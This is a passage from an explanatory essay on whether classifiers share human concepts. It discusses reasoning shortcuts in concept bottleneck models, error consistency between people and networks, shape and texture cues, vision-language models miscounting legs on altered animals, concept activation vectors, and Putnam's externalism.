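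A photograph of a cow on a beach is enough to expose a grass detector, but if a test scores only the swapped network's actions under the ordinary rule, no photograph can expose the swap, because the table already covers every combination. In Quine's rabbit example, assent and dissent likewise fit several translations equally well. Unlike Quine's linguist, engineers can read the intermediate labels and compare them with the picture. To do this on a large scale, they need people to label the features, which is the expense they were trying to avoid.

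### What determines the number of shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*, which they define as an assignment of the intermediate labels that fits the training answers as well as any other could but doesn't match the true features. More training on the same kind of data can't remove it, because there is no error left to reduce.

They also show how to count the shortcuts in an idealised task, where the picture determines its features and the features determine the answer. Let g be the true combination of features, α(g) the combination that the network outputs, and β the rule. An assignment α fits the data if

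β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Of the assignments that pass this test, one is the intended one and the rest are shortcuts. In the driving example, "neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the network has to identify it correctly. It can map each of the other three combinations to any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, 26 of them shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap, and another is to output "red light" alone whenever there is any reason to stop.

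The number depends on four things:

- *The rule.* If the car had to do something different in each of the four situations, the right action would reveal the situation, and there would be no shortcuts.
- *The training data.* Suppose a network has to learn to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.
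- *The training objective.* Engineers can require the system to redraw the picture from its labels. This discourages the network from giving two different digits the same label, but a network that swaps two digits can still redraw them.
- *The network's design.* A network that sees two digits at once can report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. One that reads each digit separately cannot.

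Training on a second rule can also help. If the network has to produce the right action under both the ordinary and the emergency rule, only three of the 26 shortcuts remain. In those three, the network recognises every pedestrian and misreports the light only when a pedestrian is present, when neither rule depends on the light.

### Digit sums and driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. The models learned from the sum of each pair, without labels for the individual digits. In one experiment, where the training data included every possible pair, the researchers collected 30 nearly perfect models for each method and found shortcuts in 83% to 100% of them. The shortcuts disappeared when they made the models read each digit separately. This is probably because a network that reads both digits together can report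 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, but if it reads them separately, two identical digits that add up to 8 can only be fours.

Reading digits separately was not enough when the training data left out most of the pairs. In the next experiment, the researchers trained on 16 of the 100 pairs, half of them with two even digits and half with two odd ones. This allowed a model to confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a label's uses that are correct and the share of its true cases that the model finds.

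| F1 score | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, no remedy | 85.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Digits, no remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Digits, with some direct labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digits, with direct labels and a penalty for uneven use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Digits, with both of these and redrawing | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The scores in the second row are far below what random guessing would give, so these models had learned to tell the digits apart but systematically mislabeled them. The penalty for uneven use pushes a model to use all the digit labels about equally often. This suits digits, but it could do harm in a task where some features are rare.

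In a third experiment, with only three pairs of digits, models trained on sums alone scored 0.0 on the digits, while those trained on sums and products scored at least 98.3. A second task won't always work so well. Given 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a network could swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 without changing any sum or product, although Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) claim in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, that asking for both would leave only the correct reading.

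The driving experiment used frames from real journeys. DeepProbLog had to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 features of the scene.

| Training | F1, actions | F1, features |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with the penalty for uneven use | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and feature labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Feature labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Even a network trained directly on the features scored only about 60 on them, partly because some of the human labels were poor, so 60 is a fairer comparison than 100 for the 39.4 in the first row. The gap of about 21 points is probably due to shortcuts, though the definition of a shortcut applies only loosely to a model whose actions are also far from perfect. Adding the feature labels improved the features but lowered the action score by about three points.

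For some actions, the model trained on actions alone gave the same combination of features whatever was in the scene. This is harder to repair than a swap of two labels, which an engineer can correct by exchanging the names. If the network gives pedestrians and red lights the same label, renaming cannot separate them. None of the remedies listed in the overview has prevented every shortcut in these driving scenes, although researchers have not yet tried several of them there.

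### When the model learns the rule as well

An ordinary concept bottleneck model also has to learn the rule that turns concepts into a label from data, which gives it more ways to go wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, used the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. A model can replace every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1 and still answer correctly for every pair. With digits from 0 to 4, they counted about 100,000 shortcuts when the model learns the rule, compared with 64 when people supply it.

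They also prove that if the number of shortcuts is zero, any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended features and rule, apart from harmless changes such as a different order or different names. The proof relies on the same idealised conditions as the count, and on the assumption that the model can't gain by hedging between two combinations of features that lead to different answers.

Their experiments fit this pattern. On ordinary digit sums, which allow no shortcuts when the network reads the digits separately, all the models scored at least 80 on the digits. On the odd-or-even task, all scored at least 90 on the answers, but none scored above 49 on the digits. DeepProbLog scored only 43 on the digits even with the correct rule.

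In a further experiment, the researchers trained a concept bottleneck model on data without any pairs that had an even digit first and an odd digit second, then tested it on those pairs.

| Extra help in training | F1, familiar pairs | F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Practice in applying the rule to the true digits | 99 | 1 |
| Labels for all the digits | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

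One shortcut in this test is to code odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second digit's code from the first's. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, which the model learns to label "odd". The opposite order gives −1, which never occurred in training. The third row shows that complete feature labels did not prevent this kind of shortcut. They constrain how the network encodes the digits, but the model can still learn a rule that works only for the pairs it was trained on.

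Engineers can sometimes check a task for shortcuts before training a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the training constraints as a puzzle and traces unwanted solutions to symmetries, as in a small addition problem where exchanging 1 and 2 breaks none of the constraints. Checking every such exchange is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts, because a task may prevent all swaps of two labels and still allow three labels to rotate.

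*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes another method, which trains five to ten networks that all choose the right actions but differ as much as possible in their labels. If some swap pedestrians with red lights and others don't, their averaged predictions will be uncertain for those two labels and confident for green lights, which shows people which labels to check. The average has to record how the labels depend on each other. Suppose it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each when a lone pedestrian is crossing. A system that treats the two as independent will calculate a 25% chance that neither is present, and so a 25% chance that the car should go.

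### A bird without a bill

Having people label the features directly can remove a simple swap, but according to the overview, in the worst case they would have to label every possible combination of features. For the 21 yes-or-no features in the driving scenes, that could mean about two million combinations.

Direct labels also don't determine which parts of an image the network uses. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained the first part of a concept bottleneck model on a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The labels covered 112 features of the birds but didn't mark where each feature was in the picture. When the researchers edited the bill out of a photograph, the network still predicted a black bill, a bill shorter than the head and an "all-purpose" bill shape, all with high confidence. When they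 removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three with high confidence.

This one edited photograph can't show how often the problem occurs, but there is good reason to expect it, because features of birds go together. A network that recognises a species by its wings can often predict what its bill is like. Across the collection, the network was less accurate on pictures with only one of two closely linked features than on pictures with both or neither. Heidemann and colleagues found a similar problem with German traffic signs, where the digits 1 and 2 often appear together. Removing the 1 from a sign barely changed the output for "number 1", but removing the 2 lowered it.

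The researchers studied the cause more closely with computer-generated pictures of solid shapes. In one set, a ring and a faceted ball always appeared together. On new pictures where the two appeared independently, the models were 99.5% accurate for the ring and 43.1% for the ball. They had apparently learned to recognise the ring, which is easier, and to report the ball whenever they found a ring. An ordinary test set, in which the two shapes also always appeared together, would not have revealed this.

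Giving more weight to pictures that contained only one of the two shapes helped, as extra weight for rare groups did with waterbirds. When the shapes were strongly but not perfectly correlated (0.94), accuracy for the ball rose from 71.9% to 80.6%. This remedy needs some pictures that show one feature without the other, and it is much harder to apply when dozens of features are linked, as they are in birds.

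### Named features as explanations

If the swapped network stops for a pedestrian, the explanation will be "red light". This named feature looks like an explanation that anyone can check, but checking the logic will not reveal the mistake, because every step from the label to the action is correct. A mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, since it could show only that the car stops whenever the network outputs "pedestrian".

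The bird network's mistake is more subtle, and arguably not a mistake. A birdwatcher who sees a crow with its head behind a branch will also say that it has a black bill. This is true of the bird, but it doesn't explain how she identified it, because she inferred the bill's color from the species, not the species from the bill. If a concept bottleneck model does the same, a user who reads "crow, because of the black bill" will wrongly believe that the model examined the bill.

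*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a broader failure. It used explanation methods to trace named features back to the picture, and the features did not seem to correspond to anything meaningful there. Explanation methods also have weaknesses, as the experiments with wolves and foxes showed, so removing the feature from the picture is the more convincing test.

The probabilities can also carry information that isn't part of the named concepts, a problem known as leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several earlier studies of leakage and some attempted fixes. Suppose a network gives "black bill" a probability of 0.91 for every crow and 0.97 for every raven. Both birds have black bills, so the feature looks right each time, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. A user who saw that the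 bill was black and corrected 0.91 to 1 might change the answer from crow to raven.

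## How agreement on concepts is measured

Most classifiers, unlike concept bottleneck models, give only a final answer. To find out whether that answer depends on anything like a human concept, researchers compare the mistakes of people and machines, test classifiers on altered pictures, compare judgments of which things are alike, or examine a network's internal activity. Each method measures only part of concept agreement.

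### Agreement on errors

When two students both score 90% in an exam, a teacher can learn something about how they worked by checking whether they got the same questions wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply this idea to people and neural networks. Their measure, error consistency, uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

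Observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two unrelated observers would reach by chance, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) if their accuracies are p and q.

Suppose two observers each get 900 of 1,000 pictures right. By chance, they would share 10 of their 100 mistakes, and their agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they share 20 mistakes, they agree on 84% of the pictures, which is barely better than chance, and κ is 0.02/0.18, or 0.11. If they share 75, they agree on 95%, and κ is 0.13/0.18, or 0.72.

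The grass detector and the shape classifier from the cow and camel example agree on 90.5% of the original photographs. Both are 95% accurate, so the expected agreement is also 90.5%, and κ is zero. On the evenly mixed set, the actual and expected agreement both fall to 50%, so κ is still zero. Unlike label agreement, κ correctly indicates on both sets that the classifiers use different concepts.

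Geirhos and colleagues used answers from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The table gives average results for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. CORnet-S is a network modelled on the primate visual system.

| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
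| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but their mistakes matched people's only slightly more often than chance. Agreement between networks and people was also close to zero on line drawings, and networks with better ImageNet scores agreed with people no more closely on either kind of picture. On silhouettes, though, the more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes. All the networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

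A high κ would not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that put any list in the same order by different methods. They also hold that a κ of zero implies different strategies. That goes a little too far, because two people with identical concepts would have a κ near zero if their only mistakes were slips of the mouse. Slips can't explain the result here, because people made the same mistakes as each other on the same pictures far more often than chance would predict.

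κ records only whether each answer is right, so two observers count as agreeing when one mistakes a cow for a dog and the other mistakes it for a lorry. It also requires a fair number of mistakes, which is why the researchers used odd pictures. A difference in accuracy between observers limits how high κ can go. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%. Even if a network scoring 54% failed on every silhouette that people failed on, κ could reach only about 0.56.

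### Conflicting and missing features

A well-known 2019 experiment by Geirhos, Rubisch and others used pictures with mismatched shapes and textures. For example, a program gave a picture of a boat the texture of a chair, and the researchers recorded whether people and networks answered "boat" or "chair". People mostly went by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture. Many researchers came to see this as the basic difference between human and machine vision.

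Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, find three faults in the test:

- The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline from the second object.
- The texture covered the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupied only part of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

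They also object that a conflict between cues shows which cue wins, not how much a network needs each one. Suppose a network can recognise a boat from its outline alone or its surface texture alone, but follows the texture whenever the two conflict. In the conflict test, it would seem to depend entirely on texture. If we removed the texture instead, it would still recognise every boat. Both results would be correct, because the first test measures which cue the network follows in a conflict and the second measures whether it needs texture.

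Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories and altered each photograph in several ways. They cut it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts, such as a wheel or an ear. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and a greyscale version removed colour. Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names. The table shows how much of their normal accuracy people and networks kept.

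| Accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Shapes of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like the basic ResNet-50 depend mainly on the shapes of parts and have no inherent bias towards texture. The claim about shape is less secure than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removed more information.

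Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so that network did depend on texture more than people do. This supports a weaker form of the 2019 finding for networks of that kind. But the same design with modern training was much closer to people on every alteration, so the greater dependence on texture isn't a fixed property of the design.

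CLIP came closest of the 12 models. Some of the models may have had an advantage, because modern training often includes altered pictures, and a few of those alterations resemble the shuffled squares. The percentages are also averages, so CLIP and a person could each lose 24% of their accuracy on quite different photographs, and only a measure like κ would show the difference. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which networks that coped well with altered pictures still made different errors from people.

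The same method gave different results on other kinds of images. The performance of networks trained on medical images generally dropped most when colour was removed, and networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. Neither is necessarily a fault, because colour matters in diagnosing skin disease, and fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Burgert and colleagues tested people only on everyday objects, so we don't know whether specialists depend on the same cues.

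### Animals with an extra leg

Another way to test a concept is to change a feature that nearly always goes with it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used an image generator to make pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They then asked models that answer questions about pictures, "How many legs does this animal have?" They ran similar tests with altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The main models had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures.

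| Model | Correct, animals with an extra leg | Correct, average of all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.0% | 16.6% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 18.5% |
| Grok-4 | 2.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Molmo-72B | 48.9% | 36.4% |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4% | 33.3% |

When the five models in the main experiment miscounted an animal's legs, they gave the usual number for that animal 94% of the time. People did far better. Under a time limit, they scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, and they counted legs almost perfectly when given two seconds.

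The optical illusions show the problem especially clearly. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues also drew versions of this and other illusions with the correct answer reversed. In the altered Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, the two circles really did differ in size. The model o3 answered 92% of questions about the original illusions correctly but only 9% about the altered ones. A program that always gave the textbook answer, regardless of the image, would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions.

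Like these models, people infer from the word "chicken" that the animal has two legs, so the inference alone doesn't show that the models lack the concept of a leg or of a chicken. But people drop the inference when they can see a third leg, and the models don't. The test is therefore about inferences, which the other picture tests mostly leave out, and in particular what happens when an inference conflicts with the evidence.

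The results also depend a good deal on how a model answers. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B can mark the position of each thing they count. On the questions where Molmo-72B did this, it got 90% of the animals right. Moondream-2B did best on legs, although it has only two billion adjustable values, far fewer than the large commercial models. But it scored zero on the patterned grids, so it is not resistant to expectations in general.

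Prompts also affected accuracy. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one normal and one altered animal, each labelled with its correct number of legs, and told it that the next animal was unusual. Its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8.3%, and some of its answers included doubts about whether the examples were labelled correctly. A low score therefore reflects a model's default behaviour, and the model may do much better with a different prompt.

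*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports a similar test of two small models from the Qwen2.5-VL family. Both initially scored 0% on the altered animals. They scored between 22% and 35% after training on simple computer drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals, in which the number of legs varied. They improved less, and less consistently, on altered things other than animals, so they had probably learned little more than to check legs.

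The newest large commercial models that Vo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Grok-4, date from 2025. Later models may well do better. GPT-5 already got 85% of the altered chess positions right, about twice the score of o3 or o4-mini, though it still failed on nearly all the images with extra legs.

### Judging similarity

A classifier's label for a picture does not show how the classifier relates that picture to others. Psychologists study such relations in people with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three things and picks the one least like the other two. Each choice also identifies the most similar pair, so many answers together show which things the person treats as alike. With ten animals, there are 120 possible sets of three.

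Researchers can put the same question to a neural network without asking it for a label. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a program calculates the similarity s between each pair of lists. The remaining picture is the odd one out. To allow for uncertainty, the program can give each pair a probability:

P(i and j are the most similar pair) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

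If the similarities for penguin and chicken, penguin and whale, and chicken and whale are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the whale is the most likely odd one out.

An odd-one-out test can reveal that a network relies on background cues. Shown photographs of a cow on grass, a cow on a beach and a sheep on grass, most people would pick out the sheep. A network that represented mainly the scenery would pick out the cow on the beach, even if a later step still labelled all three animals correctly.

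The choice of triplets matters because almost any network trained on photographs will separate a robin from two lorries, but agreeing with people about a robin, a finch and an ostrich requires finer distinctions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) aims to bring networks closer to people on both broad and fine distinctions, and introduces a new set of human data called Levels. According to Burgert and colleagues, a 2023 study by Muttenthaler and others found that agreement with people's conceptual structure depends more on what a network learns from than on its size.

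A well-known weakness of using similarity to measure concepts is that things can be alike in some respects and not in others. A penguin is like a chicken in being a bird and like a whale in living at sea, so someone who pairs it with the whale may still know that it is a bird. Disagreement about a triplet can therefore come from interpreting the question differently. Agreement is also limited evidence, because a network may represent animals much as people do and still base its final label on some other cue.

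### Looking inside the network

All these tests treat the network as a sealed box. A *concept activation vector* is an attempt to find a human concept in its internal activity. For a network that labels wolves, a researcher who suspects snow would proceed like this:

1. Collect some photographs with snow and some without.
2. Run the network on them and record the activity at one layer, which is a list of numbers for each photograph.
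3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of lists.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the snowy side. This direction, v, is the concept activation vector.

The next step is to find out whether snow affects the label. If a(x) is the layer's activity for photograph x, and h turns that activity into a score for "wolf", the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

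The gradient ∇h measures how much the score changes when each number changes slightly. If S(x) is positive, shifting the activity slightly towards snow would raise the score for "wolf". Researchers usually report the share of wolf photographs for which S(x) is positive, and compare it with the share for directions fitted to random groups of pictures.

The vector captures whatever separates the two groups of photographs, which may not be the concept it is named after. Snowy photographs are also pale, and the deliberately faulty wolf classifier responded to any light background. A vector fitted to snowy photographs would therefore probably have scored highly, and the researcher would have wrongly named the cue "snow". The usual score also depends only on the sign of the effect, so a cue with a tiny positive influence on every photograph scores 100%. Results can vary with the layer and the example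 photographs.

Even a perfect separation in step 3 shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. For example, Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model consisting of an image network and a language model. A linear classifier fitted to the image network's activity could tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones with 95% accuracy. The complete model got 50%, the same as guessing, because it answered "four" almost every time. A linear classifier still reached 89% at the last layer of the language model.

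Vo and colleagues infer that the model's image network detects the extra leg and its language model overrides this with memorised knowledge. This is plausible, but the 95% has another possible cause. An image generator added the fifth leg to an existing picture, and the editing may have left other traces that the linear classifier could have used instead of counting legs. The researchers also got 99% on pictures of four and five plain rectangles, where such traces are much less likely. So the image network can represent the difference between four and five things, though this doesn't prove that it did so for the legs.

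The most serious limitation is that the researcher has to suspect snow before collecting pictures of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations help when nobody has a suspect. They planted spurious features in training data, so that they had networks which verifiably relied on them, and then assessed three kinds of explanation:

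- *Feature attribution* highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. LIME is one such method.
- *Concept activation* uses vectors like the one for snow.
- *Training point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

The methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know about the spurious feature, especially if it was something hard to see, such as a blurred background. As in the fox experiment, a heat map shows only where the important pixels are, so someone who hasn't thought of blur will probably think the grass is the spurious feature. Nobody would make a concept activation vector for blur without already suspecting it.

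Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution could make a network appear to rely on a spurious feature when it didn't. This is arguably a worse fault, since an engineer might waste time correcting a classifier that didn't need it or stop believing the warnings.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is milder, concluding in its subtitle that "some" explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown spurious features. The paper proposes a way to score every type of explanation on the same scale. It's quite possible that some methods work better than others, but a good score in such an experiment applies only to features that researchers planted. Later evidence from ordinary data, such as the 2026 tests of heat maps on chest X-rays, is discouraging.

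### How often people share a concept

A machine can't fairly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people differ even over common words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each person one of ten animals or ten politicians. Someone assigned "finch" answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person judged 36 such pairs, each of them twice.

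People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, with each group representing one variant of the concept. The model doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Before accounting for a person's answers, it assigns them a chance of joining each existing group in proportion to the group's size, and a small chance of starting a new one. With 90 people already sorted, the chance of starting a new group is 1 in 91. To support a new group, the answers have to differ enough to outweigh this preference for few groups.

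| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of each concept in the sample | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Chance that two random people share a variant | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

The second row depends mostly on the largest groups. If 60% of people have one variant and two other variants are held by 20% each, the chance that two people have the same variant is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%. A word can have a dozen variants while most people share one of them. But for some animals, two people chosen at random would usually have different variants.

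In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Their answers produced 6 to 11 variants for each animal, close to the first result, although the questions were quite different. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether they are graceful.

The differences between these variants are much finer than the difference between a wolf and a patch of snow. People who disagree about whether a seal is graceful will almost always agree about which animals are seals. The experiments measured similarities and inferences and didn't ask anyone to label a picture, so a 14% chance that two people share a variant doesn't mean they name the animal differently 86% of the time. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people may differ over what "graceful" means rather than over seals.

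The estimated number of variants could be too high or too low. The researchers point out that more questions, or a less uniform group of participants, might have revealed further differences. But people answered each question twice in one session and may have remembered some of their first answers. That would make them look more consistent than they are, and the model would count some random variation as a real difference in concepts.

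The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They usually guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. If people are this poor at judging whether others share their concepts, their impression that a machine shares them is also weak evidence that it does.

A reasonable standard for a machine is that it should differ from people no more than they differ from each other. Error consistency suits this comparison. On the pictures with mismatched textures, ResNet-50's κ with people was about a fifth of the κ between two people, so it failed by a wide margin. Researchers could apply the same standard to similarity by giving a machine the 36 questions about finches and adding its answers to the human ones. If the statistical model put the machine in a group with people, its concept of a finch would be within the normal human range,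 at least on those questions. If the machine ended up in a group of its own, it might still be no more unusual than the occasional person who is also placed alone.

Models should be held to a stricter standard where people agree. People disagree about whether seals are graceful, so a model that describes them that way still matches some people's concept of a seal, but almost no one would accept a description of seals as having feathers.

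## Whether a different cue means a different concept

Rane and colleagues cite the wolf classifier as evidence that machines can share our words without sharing our concepts. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The classifier answers "wolf" because of the snow.
2. People who call an animal a wolf do not go by snow.
3. If two users of a word go by different cues, they have different concepts.
4. So the classifier's concept of a wolf is different from ours.

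The wolf experiment supports step 1, and few people would dispute step 2. Rane and colleagues don't state step 3, but they need something like it, and it is false as stated. A blind person may recognise dogs by their bark and a deaf person by their shape. They share no cue, yet they agree about nearly every dog and expect the same things of it. If a recorded bark fools the blind person, she will stop calling its source a dog when she finds the loudspeaker. So her cue is only part of what governs her use of "dog".

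The wolf classifier does much worse than this on unusual cases, and it never retracts a label. But there are reasonable grounds for denying that its label "wolf" expresses a different concept, or that its mistakes show what it has learned.

### Elms and beeches

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam writes that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" refers only to elms. If he points at a beech and says "elm", he has made a mistake rather than correctly applied a private word that means "elm or beech".

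Putnam gives two reasons why a word can refer to something its user can't recognise. One is that the user can rely on other speakers who do recognise it, which he calls the division of linguistic labour. For example, people who wear gold rings want them to be real gold, but few can test the metal, so they rely on those who can.

The other is the world itself. Suppose that a distant planet, Twin Earth, is like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about "water". The first man's word would still have referred to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ. People teach the word by pointing at samples, and it applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples, even if nobody can yet tell which liquids are the same. Philosophers call the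 view that meaning depends on such outside facts *externalism*.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) extend this view to AI systems. On their account, what a system's outputs are about depends on its environment and the society around it, not on its internal computation. People who label training examples tie the output to a property of those examples. In one of their cases, a system's odd answer about a sign is a misclassification only if the system really was a stop sign detector. By the same reasoning, a classifier that relies on snow can be a bad wolf detector rather than a good snow detector, so that it is wrong about the husky when it labels a husky in the snow "wolf".

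Photographs can't settle which description is right, because a bad wolf detector and a good snow detector of this kind give the same answers. But engineers take the externalist view whenever they report an error rate. The camera-trap classifier made mistakes at new sites only if "coyote" in its output means coyote. If "wolf" meant whatever leads the classifier to output "wolf", the classifier could never be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that any good theory of what a network's states mean must explain how error is possible and distinguish meaning from correlation.

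They also expect such a theory to help predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network, and externalism helps less with that. Knowing that "wolf" refers to wolves doesn't help anyone predict that the answer will change when the snow disappears, because that prediction depends on knowing the cue.

The objection therefore counts against one phrase in *Concept Alignment*, that the classifier learned "wolf" to mean the snow. It does little to undermine the next sentence, which calls the AI misaligned with "our understanding of the concepts those words represent", because a person can use a word to refer to something they misunderstand. Putnam himself separates concept from reference, since he has one concept for both elms and beeches, but his two words refer to different trees. If a concept is what determines how someone applies a label and what they infer from it, Putnam's concept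 of an elm differs from a forester's, although they are talking about the same trees.

### Who corrects the classifier

Training labels also do less than pointing to settle what a name refers to. Someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is water" has told the learner that other things count as water if they are the same liquid. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker will withdraw the example. The wolf classifier received only pictures and names, and nothing indicated that the names were for animals.

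Cappelen and Dever leave open whether a label attaches to the property that the training examples share or to the one that the labellers had in mind. The first option doesn't settle what the label "wolf" attaches to in the wolf classifier, because all its pictures of wolves also had snow. It works better for the cows and camels, since a few of the cows stood on sand and only the animal was common to every picture labelled "cow". On the second option, "wolf" attaches to wolves, but this is awkward because the researchers chose the pictures to produce a classifier that relied on something else. The camera-trap classifier is a clearer case for the externalist, because its makers wanted it to recognise animals.

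According to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Making AI Intelligible* starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as human sentences, and then asks how they come to have them. That is a natural place to start with a chatbot's prose, but the dispute over a wolf classifier that relies on snow is about whether its outputs do have the same contents. Cappelen and Dever's later *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) considers the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike ours, and holds that whatever fixes those contents will also be alien to some extent.

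The obvious reply to the elm example is that Putnam accepts correction. He knows that he can't tell the trees apart, and if a forester tells him that his elm is a beech, he will stop calling it an elm. His account of linguistic labour depends on this cooperation between ordinary speakers and experts. A fixed classifier can't be corrected in this way, because its adjustable values stop changing when training ends. If a zoologist objects to its answer, it will still give the same answer to the same photograph. Training corrected it only when it gave a wrong name, and in those 20 pictures the snow always led to the right name.

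An externalist can answer that the people who run the classifier defer on its behalf. When online workers marked irrelevant words in the newsgroup posts, for example, the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Some things also have a meaning without accepting any correction. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about the fuel because its makers built it to show how much is in the tank. This seems right, but nobody would say the gauge has a concept of fuel. The word on its dial gets its meaning from the people who make and read gauges, and the same could be true of "wolf" on a classifier's screen.

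Putnam also limits how much a speaker can leave to experts. Some words, such as "chair", involve no division of labour. Every speaker today has to be able to recognise water reliably in normal conditions, even if only a few could distinguish it from a liquid that closely resembles it. "Cow" and "pedestrian" seem closer to "chair" and "water" than to "elm". Deferring to zoologists would hardly excuse a speaker who regularly failed to recognise cows on beaches. "Wolf" and "husky" fall somewhere in between, since many competent speakers confuse the two animals, though not because of the background.

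### Performance and competence

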